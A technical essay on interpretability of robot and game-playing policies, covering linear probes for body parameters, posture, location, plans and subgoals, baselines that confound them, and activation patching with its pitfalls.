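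Designers sometimes train an explicit estimate of the body, as Kumar and colleagues and Bohlinger and Peters did, and reading a parameter from it only checks that the training worked. OpenAI's probe is more of a discovery, since nothing in training explicitly required the recurrent state to encode the cube's size. The quadruped of Gravina and colleagues, which has to infer joint failures, is a natural candidate for a similar probe of the body itself rather than an object it handles. Probing for the failed joint from the moment of failure onward would show how many strides the policy needs to detect the fault.

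### Gain, mass and the ratio between them

Some body parameters are out of reach for any probe, because the policy has no way to learn them. Suppose a robot moves along a line with acceleration

a = g·u / m,

where u is the command, g the gain of the motor and m the robot's mass. A body with gain 2 and mass 4 accelerates at 0.5u, and so does a body with gain 1 and mass 2. From the same starting point, the same commands produce the same motion in both, and so the same observations and the same activations. The policy can learn only the ratio r = g/m. For free movement it needs nothing else, because the command for a desired acceleration a* is u = a*/r.

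A probe for mass can score perfectly while reading only r, the ratio of gain to mass. If every body in the data has gain 1, then m = 1/r, so the probe can get the mass from the ratio. Holding out whole bodies won't expose the problem if they have gain 1 too. On a body with gain 2 and mass 4, the same probe returns a mass of 2.

If the gain varies as well, the score depends on how gain and mass vary together. Logarithms make this easy to work out, because log r = log g − log m. When log g and log m have equal variances and correlation ρ, the best linear prediction of log m from log r has

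R² = (1 − ρ) / 2.

The table applies this formula to three sets of bodies and adds three in which mass fixes the gain or the gain never changes.

| How the gain varies across bodies | R² for log mass, from the ratio alone |
|---|---|
| Same gain in every body | 1 |
| Heavier bodies tend to have weaker motors (ρ = −0.8) | 0.90 |
| Gain independent of mass (ρ = 0) | 0.50 |
| Heavier bodies tend to have stronger motors (ρ = 0.8) | 0.10 |
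| Gain proportional to the square root of mass | 1 |
| Gain proportional to mass | 0 |

Randomising gain and mass independently is the usual remedy for a correlated data set, but in the third row a probe for mass still reaches an R² of 0.5 on a policy that represents only their ratio. In the fourth row, robots with more mass have stronger motors, as real ones tend to. This correlation lowers the score because the two effects cancel in the ratio.

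A better check uses test bodies that share a ratio but differ in mass. A probe that only reads the ratio makes the same prediction for all of them, so its R² within each group can't exceed 0. It also helps to probe for the ratio directly. If the ratio is much easier to decode than either the gain or the mass, the policy has probably learned the combination that its movements reveal.

Pushing the robot with a known force F can resolve the ambiguity, because the acceleration becomes (g·u + F)/m. With no command and a push of 4 newtons, a 4 kg body accelerates at 1 m/s² and a 2 kg body at 2 m/s². If the strength of the push is unknown, the ambiguity returns, because a heavier body pushed harder can move the same way as a lighter one.

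Carrying a load also distinguishes the two bodies. With an extra 2 kg, the body with gain 2 and mass 4 accelerates at 2u/6, or about 0.33u, and the body with gain 1 and mass 2 accelerates at u/4, or 0.25u. A policy trained only on free movement would treat them alike and give at least one of them the wrong command. A policy trained with known loads could represent mass and gain separately, which would help it choose the right command for each body.

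The same reasoning suggests another explanation for OpenAI's low accuracy on cube mass. The Rubik's cube policy moves the cube slowly and deliberately, so the mass may have little effect on what the hand senses. If so, the policy may lack information about mass even when it would be useful.

### Posture when the joints are already an input

Joint angles pose the opposite problem, because most robots measure them. If the policy receives the readings, the baseline from the current observation scores 1, and no probe on the activations can beat it. The remaining questions are how prominent the posture is in a given layer and which part of the network retains it.

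*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. A single network learned four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart, with a forepaw. The network received images from a camera on the head, joint angles and velocities, the positions of the paws, touch signals, and the body's orientation and acceleration.

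The network has two recurrent parts. The first, called the core, is trained only through the value estimate. The second, the policy module, consists of one to three LSTM layers and produces the actions. It receives the core's output and also receives the proprioceptive readings directly.

Merel and colleagues tested whether similar movements came with similar network activity, rather than fitting probes. They sorted moments of behaviour into 50 clusters, averaged the activity within each, and measured how well the pairwise similarities between clusters in activity agreed with those in movement. The policy layers agreed best with fast movements, at 5 to 25 cycles per second, while the core agreed moderately, and more with slow movements. The core's activity also differed strongly between tasks, whereas the policy layers' activity overlapped. The policy layers showed no strong explicit encoding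 of movements or forces, even close to the motor output.

The architecture partly explains the split. The policy module receives fresh joint readings at every step, so the core has little need to store them. The core also feeds the value estimate, which depends more on the task and on progress than on any single joint angle.

The weak match with movements and forces doesn't mean that a probe would fail to read them. The measure of agreement, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), can be written for centred activity X and centred behaviour Y as

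CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It gives more weight to directions in which activity varies a lot. Suppose a layer has two independent units, one that follows the task with variance 9 and one that follows the knee angle with variance 1. The CKA between this layer and the knee angle is 1/√82, or about 0.11, although a linear probe would read the angle with an R² of 1. Merel and colleagues treat the agreement as a direct reflection of what a linear decoder could distinguish, which this example contradicts. Their result is better evidence about what dominates the activity than about what it contains.

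### Robot state in vision-language-action models

π0.5 is one of the vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build a robot policy on top of a network pretrained on images and text. Many of them generate the movement in a separate module called the action expert.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to four VLAs. They averaged the pretrained backbone's activations over all its tokens and reported the best layer for each variable. The probes decoded the hand's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00 and its orientation with an R² between 0.53 and 0.99. Scores were clearly lower for the robot's commanded movements than for its state.

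How much these scores mean depends on each model's inputs. π0.5 had the highest average score for continuous variables, but its prompt includes the robot's state as text, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* A probe on the backbone may therefore be reading those numbers back from the prompt. OpenVLA, another of the four models, receives one image and no joint readings. Its scores fall within the same ranges, so it must have recovered the hand's position from the image.

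Recovering a hand's position from a picture is a visual skill, and the backbone may have had it before any robot training. The right baseline would be the same probe applied to the pretrained backbone before that training.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses more carefully controlled data to study MolmoBot, a VLA whose backbone gets only images and text, while its action expert also gets joint readings. In ordinary episodes the gripper's position correlates with the stage of the task, so the researchers teleported the simulated arm to poses all over the workspace. They trained the probes in some houses and tested them in others. A linear readout limited to three dimensions predicted the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and errors smaller than the gripper's width. Adding more dimensions did not improve it. On recordings of real robots, the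 scores for three VLAs ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for position and from 0.52 to 0.69 for wrist orientation.

The researchers also used the wrist to distinguish a joint reading from a visual estimate. MolmoBot's wrist turns from −172.8° to +172.8°, so its two extremes are only about 14° apart in space and look almost alike, but the joint sensor gives them opposite values. The action expert's activity differed greatly between the two extremes. The researchers then overrode the joint limit in simulation and turned the wrist through a full circle. The images and the backbone's activity returned to where they began, but the action expert's activity did not. The backbone evidently represents how the wrist looks, while the action expert represents the number from the sensor.

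When the researchers edited the action expert's activity to indicate that the wrist was turned further than it was, the policy turned the wrist back by about 0.33° for every degree of the edit. The policy treated the edited angle as the current position and corrected for it, which an ordinary readout could not have predicted.

The same thing may explain an odd finding in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Jeong, Choi and colleagues shifted the activations of a successor to OpenVLA along the direction used to read the gripper's current height. Shifting towards "higher" lowered the gripper by a median of 4.2 mm relative to the opposite shift. A direction calculated from the effect on the model's actions raised it by 9.8 mm. If the first direction carries an estimate of the gripper's position, shifting towards "higher" would make that estimate too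 high, and the policy should lower the gripper to compensate.

A policy can also depend on the hand's position in a way that does not help it do the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into the action expert during another. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on the wrong block or on nothing. The activations specify a place in the workspace, so a probe that predicts workspace coordinates would score well on them, but they do not specify the hand's position relative to the object it is supposed to grasp.

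### Withholding the sensors

Training a policy without joint readings is a stronger test than probing for them, because it shows what else can supply the information. Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5 on 45 kitchen tasks, once without any robot state and five times with the state entering at different points. The model succeeded in 54.6% of attempts without the state and 57.7% in the best version with it. The 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.2 to 6.1 points, and the intervals for the other four versions include zero. Cameras evidently supply most of the information these tasks need, so joint angles may contribute little to success even when they are easy to decode.

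Joint readings can even do harm. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with joint readings overfit to the paths in their training data. Removing the readings raised average success from 0 to 85% when the researchers changed the height of the workspace, and from 6 to 64% when they moved things sideways. The policies without readings commanded movements relative to the current hand position and had two wide-angle cameras at the wrist, so they could observe everything relevant. A policy that relies on its joint angles does badly once they stop predicting the right movement. These findings don't really conflict with the kitchen results, which came from conditions close to those in training, where the angles were still predictive.

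The inertial measurement unit, which measures the tilt and rotation of the trunk, is the sensor worth removing from a walking robot. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid that walks without one. Its policy receives only joint measurements and is less robust than a policy with the sensor, but the robot keeps its balance and recovers from pushes. The researchers conclude that commanded and measured joint positions and velocities contain information about forces on the body, and that the policy can use this information to infer the body's orientation.

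It is plausible that the policy estimates the tilt of its trunk, but the evidence is only that it walks. A leg that stiffens whenever its joints yield more than expected might let the robot recover from a stumble without any estimate of tilt in the network. A probe for trunk tilt would give stronger evidence, provided it beat a baseline that uses the current joint readings. When both feet are flat on level ground, the leg angles alone determine the tilt, so the comparison is informative only when a foot is in the air or on a slope.

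*Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers* (Huang, Singh and Rajan, 2024) gives a smaller example, in which agents with 64 recurrent units learned to balance a pendulum upright. Some agents received the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, others only the angle. In the angle-only agents, training shaped the recurrent activity into a ring, with each position on the ring matching an angle of the pendulum. A ring suits a circular variable, but these agents received the angle as input and did not have to remember it. Velocity would be a more informative target for a probe, because computing it requires memory of at least the previous angle.

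### The space near the hand

Neuroscientists call the space within reach of the body peripersonal space. Some neurons respond to an object only when it is close to a particular body part, and the region they respond to moves with that part. These responses could be interpreted as a map of the body, but another account derives them from the value of actions.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when its hand touches an object, the hand moves 5 cm per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. An object n steps away is then worth 0.9^(n−1), which is 1 at 5 cm, 0.81 at 15 cm, 0.39 at 50 cm and 0.14 at 1 m. Moving the object from 5 cm to 15 cm away lowers its value by 0.19, but moving it from 90 cm to 1 m lowers it by only about 0.03. A unit that contributes to the agent's estimate of this value will respond most strongly to changes close to the hand, and the region it responds to will move with the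 hand, even though the agent has learned only the value of touching objects.

A probe for distance would succeed on a unit that tracks the value of contact, if that value changes with distance. To tell which one the unit tracks, a researcher could retrain the policy with contact made worthless and the geometry unchanged. A unit that tracks value should then stop varying with distance, while one that tracks distance should not. The researcher could also vary the object's speed, because an object that approaches quickly is worth more at the same distance.

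MolmoBot learns from demonstrated movements rather than from rewards, yet *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that it too represents near space differently. One set of directions in the backbone encodes the distance between gripper and target when it is under 15 cm, and another encodes it from 15 to 70 cm. Erasing 32 directions for far distances reduced the R² for those distances from 0.84 to almost zero, while the R² for near distances stayed at 0.71. The researchers attribute the split to differing precision requirements. An error of a few centimetres does no harm during the approach, but the grasp must be accurate to about one centimetre, and a single direction may not be precise enough for both.

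The demands of grasping can therefore produce a separate code for near space without any value estimate. Animals' near-body responses may have a different origin, and an agent trained by reward could have both a code that comes from grasping and one that comes from value estimates.

Touch is an extreme case because a model such as OpenVLA has no touch sensor, yet *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) includes "grasped" among the facts it probes for in that model. In ordinary episodes, contact comes at about the same point in every attempt, so a probe might only be tracking the stage of the task. The MolmoBot researchers separated the two by teleporting the object into the gripper too early, or out of it during a grasp. A probe trained on ordinary episodes was 91.3% accurate on those episodes and still detected contact well above chance when the object was teleported.

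Their probe for the stage of the task was less reliable. When they froze the arm for several actions while it was reaching, the readout moved towards "grasp", and the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. MolmoBot gets no record of its past actions, so it has to infer the stage from its current inputs. The researchers suspect that the arm is usually still when the gripper closes in demonstrations, and that the policy therefore uses stillness as the cue to grasp.

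### Altered limbs and late feedback

If the shape of the body never changes, joint angles also determine where the hand is. Take an arm with two segments of 30 cm each. With the shoulder at angle θ₁ and the elbow at θ₂, the hand is at a horizontal distance of

x = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂) centimetres.

A probe that predicts x may only be approximating this formula from the two angles. Lengthening the forearm to 36 cm tests this. With the arm stretched out horizontally, the hand is now at 66 cm, but a probe that relies on the angles and the old lengths will still predict 60. If the prediction changes to 66 after the arm has bumped into a few things, the policy represents the new length. If the policy uses a camera, the arm should be out of view so that the images don't reveal the hand's position. OpenAI's broken-joint experiment altered the body in a similar way, and adding a probe to it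 would require little more than new labels.

Late feedback tests whether the policy keeps track of its posture between readings. Suppose the joint sensors report 60 milliseconds late, which is three steps at 50 Hz. The policy must then act on the leg's current position using readings that are three steps old. The researcher trains the probe to predict the current joint angle and compares its accuracy with that of the best prediction from the late readings.

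In a steady gait that baseline is strong. For a joint that swings back and forth f times per second, a single reading that is d seconds late predicts the present angle with

R² = cos²(2πfd).

This value is 0.86 at one swing per second and 0.53 at two. Two late readings from different moments can predict a perfectly regular swing exactly, so a high score during undisturbed walking is almost uninformative.

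The researcher can fix this by making the last three commands unpredictable, for instance by adding small random amounts to them and giving the policy the resulting commands as input. These additions move the leg before any sensor can report the movement, so a probe of the activations can track the extra movement only if the network has retained the commands. To test whether the network has already converted them into a posture, as an explicit self-model would, the researcher can fit the same linear probe to the delayed sensor readings and the raw commands together. If the probe of the activations is clearly more accurate, the network has done part of the conversion itself.

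## Reading location, goals and plans

A simulator can report a joint angle at every step, but it has no record of what an agent is about to do. A researcher can still label an agent's plans by waiting until the episode ends and checking which route the agent took. Bush and colleagues labelled their Sokoban data in this way. At each step they gave every square of the 8 × 8 board two labels, both based on the rest of the episode:

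- the approach direction, which is the side from which the agent next steps onto the square;
- the push direction, which is the way the agent next pushes a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what the game will do next. Its network has three recurrent layers laid out like the board. A linear probe on one square's part of the cell state predicted both labels far better than a probe on the raw board.

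The finding is that the network stores the agent's route square by square, many moves ahead, in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum. The mere presence of this information in the activations isn't surprising, because Sokoban has no randomness and hides nothing. If the agent always takes its preferred action, the board and the recurrent state determine its whole route. Part of the score could come from the stage of the level, because more squares become "never" as the level nears completion, but the stage alone isn't enough to predict which way a box will move.

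### What "plan" means here

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The probes test for the first condition. When the researchers drew the probes' readouts as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with one arrow missing.

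The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent forms plans. In some examples, the readout first shows an obvious but impossible route for a box, then a longer one that works. In others, two boxes swap targets. The probe's labels come from moves the agent actually made, so a route the agent abandons counts as a probe error. Treating such errors as rejected plans is an interpretation, though a reasonable one when the readout's arrows connect a box to a target.

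The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra updates. The probe's macro F1 improved over these updates although the board didn't change. The researchers interpret this as the agent refining its plan. However, the score measures agreement with what the agent did afterwards. It would also improve if the agent drifted between arbitrary routes, because the route it held would match its final choice more often as that choice came closer.

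The number of levels solved is better evidence that the plans improve. The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured the probe's score and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had five steps to think. The two were strongly correlated, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only once the probe scored well. This fits their account, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one depends on the other.

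### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent acts on these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. They then added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long path. They tested the route of a box the same way in a second set of levels. Each set had 200 levels, consisting of 25 handmade levels and their rotations and reflections.

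For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five trained or five random probes, with the standard deviation across the random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
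| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors work much better, but the random ones succeed surprisingly often. The random vectors' results for the agent's route also vary so widely that some must have worked in most levels and others in almost none. They probably succeed because any strong disturbance on the short path, repeated at every step, can make the agent avoid that path. The box results for layer 3 are therefore the most convincing. A stricter control would put the trained vector for a wrong direction where "never" belongs, because the network plausibly uses that vector too.

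Editing the representation changes the route, so the policy uses it. Edits to squares several moves away also have an effect, so the representation contains more than the next move. The readouts still formed sensible routes on boards with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared partway through, which makes memorised solutions unlikely.

The tests do not rule out a policy that marks squares as attractive or unattractive and follows the marks, because adding "never" to a square would make that policy avoid it too. But in the published examples, the readouts at unedited squares also switched to the long route, which suggests that the network worked out the rest of the route around the edit. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a small version of Pac-Man and from a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

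### Keeping track of a board that is out of view

The Sokoban agent observes the whole board at every step, but the grid-world network of Yun and colleagues had to keep track of its own location. A probe read that location with 99.5% accuracy. The network learned by imitating a million demonstrations from a scripted player. In half of its training, it also received the layout just before the task was completed, because the researchers found the task too hard otherwise. This extra layout gave it some chance to learn where a series of moves leads, though it never received the layouts in between.

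The same kind of probe did very poorly on an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that the probe's hidden layer was not working out the location itself. The untrained copy also receives a signal for the position of each action in the sequence, so elapsed time alone evidently doesn't reveal location. In a larger level with four rooms, accuracy was 99.0% for the trained network, 15.8% for the untrained one, and 19.1% for the assumption that the agent had not moved. For object types on the whole board, assuming no change again beat the trained network, by 78.5 to 61.6.

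What the network retained depended on its task. In the smaller level, Yun and colleagues also trained a version without the instructions that name the target object. The player's location could still be decoded with 88.1% accuracy, but the score for the colours of objects on the board dropped from 67.4 to 21.4, barely above the untrained network's 19.7. Without an instruction, colour doesn't help to predict where the player will go.

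Another version received the current layout at every step, but a probe read the board's colours less well from it (48.5) than from the network that didn't receive the layouts (67.4). Yun and colleagues suggest that this version can get the layout from its input whenever necessary, so the activations they probed don't have to store it. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is available elsewhere in the network.

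### Subgoals inferred from movement

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained to predict the moves of expert players on a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. Each player visits coloured cells in an order set by its task. The orders are built from four fixed pairs of cells, and each pair is a subgoal. The network observes the grid and the player's position but doesn't receive the goal, so it has to infer the subgoal from the player's movements.

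Linear probes correctly identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would be right 25% of the time. Even a perfect observer would fall short of 100%, because nothing reveals the first subgoal before the player has moved.

The list of training tasks allows a more demanding baseline. There are 16 tasks of three pairs each, and every pair comes first in four tasks, second in four and third in four, so knowing the stage of the task gives no information about the subgoal. Knowing the order of the pairs helps predict it, because each pair is only ever followed by one of two others. Once the player reaches the first cell of a pair, the second cell is certain.

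A rule that uses only the last coloured cell visited is therefore right 25% of the time on the way to the first cell of the first pair, 50% of the time on the way to the first cell of the other two pairs, and always on the way to the second cell of any pair. If the tasks are equally common and all six legs are equally long, its average accuracy is (25 + 50 + 50 + 3 × 100)/6, or about 71%. A linear probe with 50% accuracy clearly recovers some information about the subgoal, but much less than the network's inputs contain.

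In the last of the six layers, accuracy fell when the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps. In another experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small linear controller for each subgoal, which changes the activations halfway through the network so that the agent heads for that subgoal. Switching these controllers on in sequence solved tasks twice as long as those in training, with the pairs in a new order. The controllers generally worked better on networks that had trained for longer, which suggests that longer training does not make the network forget subgoals.

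The fall is therefore probably because the last layer has to produce the next move, which is the same for two subgoals that both lie to the north. With more training, this layer may keep less of the information that doesn't affect the move. If so, a probe for the next move should hold steady or improve in this layer while the probe for the subgoal gets worse. The layer could also still represent the subgoal in a nonlinear form. The probes' training could matter too, since every probe was trained for 8,000 steps at the same learning rate, which may suit some layers' activations better than others.

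Steering worked best in the middle of the network, although the subgoal was also decodable in later layers. The controllers learned directly from behaviour, so their success doesn't show that the policy uses the direction the probe reads.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the stages of a task without using labels. They trained a second network to steer a frozen first network, and the second network's control signal switched almost exactly when the player's subgoal changed. When they trained the two networks together, the signal usually switched only once, at the start. The boundaries between subgoals therefore seem to depend on what the first network had already learned. During training, the second network could use the whole sequence, including future steps, so it had more evidence than a policy has while acting.

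### Earlier evidence from blind navigators and a flag game

Researchers were using location and task probes well before these studies. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained a blind agent to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, and could step forward 25 cm, turn 10° or stop. It reached the goal 95.1% of the time in unfamiliar houses, largely by following walls.

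The agent receives its own position as input, so decoding its location would not show that it had inferred where it is. Collisions are a better test, because the agent can detect a wall only by trying to step forward and failing to move. A linear probe on the recurrent state identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96%. Detecting a collision requires only a short memory, since comparing the agent's current and previous positions shows whether its last step succeeded. The agent also needs a much longer memory, because when the researchers rebuilt its state from only the most recent observations, its performance improved with the number of observations, up to about 1,000.

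Wijmans and colleagues tested what this memory contains by giving the agent's final recurrent state to a second agent, which then made the same trip. They scored each agent's efficiency by comparing its path with the shortest possible one and counting failed trips as zero. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. Two control agents, one starting with an empty memory and one with the memory of an untrained network, scored about 13 points below the second agent but about 9 above the first, so the transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points gained. The memory helped equally on the reverse trip, so the agent hadn't just stored a list of moves to repeat.

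The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to places within 2.5 m of the agent's path. Its overlap with the true plan, measured as the area common to both divided by the area covered by either, averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. But the floor must be free wherever the agent has walked, so a drawing network given a memory of the path alone could mark a strip of free space around it and fill in the rest from house layouts it learned in training. The comparison lacks a baseline in which the same drawing network receives only the path as input.

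The memory is also selective. Positions on detours that looped back were harder to decode than other past positions. This partly explains the second agent's shortcuts, since a memory without the detours describes a more direct route. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, and they suggest that those agents can succeed with simpler strategies.

The earlier study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), covered many more variables. Its agents played capture the flag, a team game in a three-dimensional maze, from camera images. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied them to the distant and recent past, the present and the future, giving 200 variables in total. They fitted a logistic regression for each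 variable on 4.5 million game situations and kept whole episodes together when splitting the data.

The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, where guessing would score 50%. The same probe scored 70% on an agent trained by playing against itself. The two agents differed in both architecture and training, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. Players see the flags' status on the screen, so a probe on the current image would be a useful baseline for such questions.

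One of the questions was whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base. A probe could predict this from the agent's position and direction of movement, without detecting any intention. The push directions in Sokoban are better evidence of a plan, because some are for boxes the agent hasn't approached yet.

Jaderberg and colleagues also repeated the probes during training. The agent's representation first contained information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. After 45,000 games, a probe could read whether a teammate held the flag, but this information was spread over many units, so a search for a single unit would have missed it. By about 200,000 games, a single unit carried the information and was active only when a teammate held the flag.

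### Separating stage, time and location

In a constructed example, a robot walks along a 30 m corridor at 1 m per step. Stage 1 ends when it picks up a key at 10 m, stage 2 when it unlocks a door at 20 m, and stage 3 when it leaves at 30 m. In an ordinary run, stage, time and location advance together, so a probe for the stage gets a perfect score whether it reads the stage, the episode clock or the robot's location.

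Three changes to the run can separate these possibilities. The true stage is 2 in each case.

| Change to the run | Output if the probe reads the clock | Output if it reads location |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the robot at 15 m until step 25 | 3 | 2 |
| At step 15, move it back from 15 m to 5 m with the key | 2 | 1 |
| Give it the key at 5 m, at step 5 | 1 | 1 |

The first two changes distinguish the clock from location, and the third distinguishes both from the stage. The extra thinking time in Sokoban is a real example of the first change, because time passes while the agent and the boxes stay in place.

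Such changes can also cause errors in the policy itself. For example, freezing MolmoBot's arm shifted both the readout and the gripper commands towards a grasp. Although the probe was wrong about the task, it may have correctly identified the stage the policy was acting on, so it is worth recording the robot's actions along with the readout.

A gentler approach is to vary ordinary runs. The researcher can start the robot at different places, make it wait for random periods, and have it fetch the key from beyond the door, so that it passes the same spot with and without the key. Where the task allows, the researcher can also vary the order of subtasks, as Kobayashi and colleagues do with their subgoals. The test is then to take pairs of moments with the same location and clock time but different stages, and check whether the probe gives a higher output for the later stage. A probe that reads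 only location or time gives both moments the same output, so it would do no better than chance. Varying runs would also help in cases like the triangular arena of Lin and colleagues, where units that looked like time cells may have been responding to location.

The probe should be trained as well as tested on the varied runs, in which the stage of the task and the clock are independent. Suppose one unit follows the stage exactly and another follows the clock, both on a standard scale. The two always agree in ordinary runs, so a ridge probe trained only on those runs, with a very small penalty, gives each unit a weight of one half. Its R² for the stage is then only 0.5 on the varied runs. If the clock unit's activity has three times the range, the probe relies mostly on the clock and its R² drops to −0.62. A probe refitted on the varied runs would reach an R² of 1 in both cases, because the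 network represents the stage perfectly.

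## Testing whether the policy uses what the probe finds

To find out whether the policy uses the stage of a task, or anything else a probe can read, a researcher has to change how the network represents it and compare the resulting behavior with a prediction. The researcher should predict the direction and size of the effect beforehand, because almost any large disturbance changes what a robot does. If the robot in the running example uses elapsed time to decide when to walk, adding one second to the elapsed time represented in its network should make it start one second early. If it falls over instead, the researcher learns only that the disturbance did harm.

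The simplest interventions change the robot's inputs or body without modifying the network. Interventions on the activations are more specific, but they can put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

### Changing the input or the body

If the researcher delays the flash by one second, a policy that times its wait from the flash should start one second later, while a policy that follows the episode clock should start at its usual time. A good control is an equally visible change that should not affect the start time, such as a flash from a different lamp.

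For the weak knee, the researcher can weaken the motor partway through an episode and predict that the policy will send larger commands to that joint. As a control, the researcher can instead load the leg so that the joint lags behind its command by the same amount. If the policy reacts the same way to both, it is responding to the lag rather than to the motor's strength.

In these tests the network computes its own activations, so they are less likely to be artificial. But the tests can't show which activations produce the effect. The policy may respond to the delayed flash through the units the probe reads or through others. If the behaviour stays the same, the policy may have failed to detect the change, or it may use the variable only in situations the test didn't include.

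### Resetting memory

Halfway through the wait, the researcher can reset the recurrent state to its value at the start of the episode. The robot should no longer start on time if that state holds the only record of the flash, but it should start as usual if it keeps time by slowly leaning. As a control, the researcher does the same reset just before the flash. Any harm from this earlier reset comes from losing other information, such as an estimate of the weak knee.

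A full reset erases everything, so it shows that the policy needs memory but not what the memory has to contain. The blind navigators of Wijmans and colleagues almost never reached the goal without memory, but that alone is not evidence of a map. Researchers can learn more by rebuilding the recurrent state from only the last k observations, as Wijmans and colleagues also did, and varying k. The robot's timing should get much worse once k is too small to include the flash. If it doesn't, the current observation may contain the time, or a layer the researcher did not reset may have kept it.

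A policy can perform worse with outdated memory than with no memory. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, changing the simulated physics partway through a trial made the policy more likely to fail than erasing its recurrent state did.

### Replacing activations with those of another episode

Activation patching copies activations from one episode into another. The researcher might record the recurrent state two seconds after the flash and insert it into a second episode one second after the flash. If the policy reads elapsed time from this state, the robot should start one second early. As a control, the researcher inserts a state recorded one second after the flash in a third episode, which should leave the start time unchanged. If the robot stumbles after the control patch, mixing two episodes is enough to disrupt its movement. The episodes should also match in posture, speed and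 body, since the patch replaces information about those too.

If the robot starts on time despite the patch, another layer may hold a second copy of the time, or the next few observations may have corrected the state.

The patch must be applied to the policy under study, with its weights frozen. Wijmans and colleagues instead trained a second agent to navigate with the first agent's memory. Training could teach the second agent to extract information that the first never used, so their experiment is closer to a probe of what the memory contains than to a test of what the first agent used.

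### Patches that create their own effect

Patching only part of the state is more specific, but it may create a combination of values that the policy never produces. For example, a clock might consist of two units that follow the cosine and sine of an eight-step cycle. Its state is (1, 0) at step 0 and (0, 1) at step 2. Copying only the first unit from step 0 into step 2 gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, while every natural state is 1 from the centre. Later layers have never received such a state, so their response may be poor evidence of how they normally behave.

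In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for many shapes and find such departures with three common intervention methods. They call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways the network does not normally use. Whether a departure counts as harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim the researcher wants to make.

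*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can even produce the predicted behaviour through an unused pathway. In a small example with two units, the first holds the seconds since the flash, but no later layer uses it. The second stays at 0 during the wait, but later layers would start the robot walking if it rose to 1. The state is therefore (1, 0) after one second and (3, 0) after three.

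Suppose the researcher patches only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the later state, (3, 0), into the earlier one, (1, 0). The patch adds the difference between the two projections, (3 − 1)/√2, times v, which is (1, 1). The new state is (2, 1), and the robot starts to walk. It walks because the patch changed the second unit, which never changes during a normal wait. The policy ignores the first unit. From this patch alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that v carries the time that the policy uses. Replacing the whole state with (3, 0) shows the mistake, because the robot then stays where it is.

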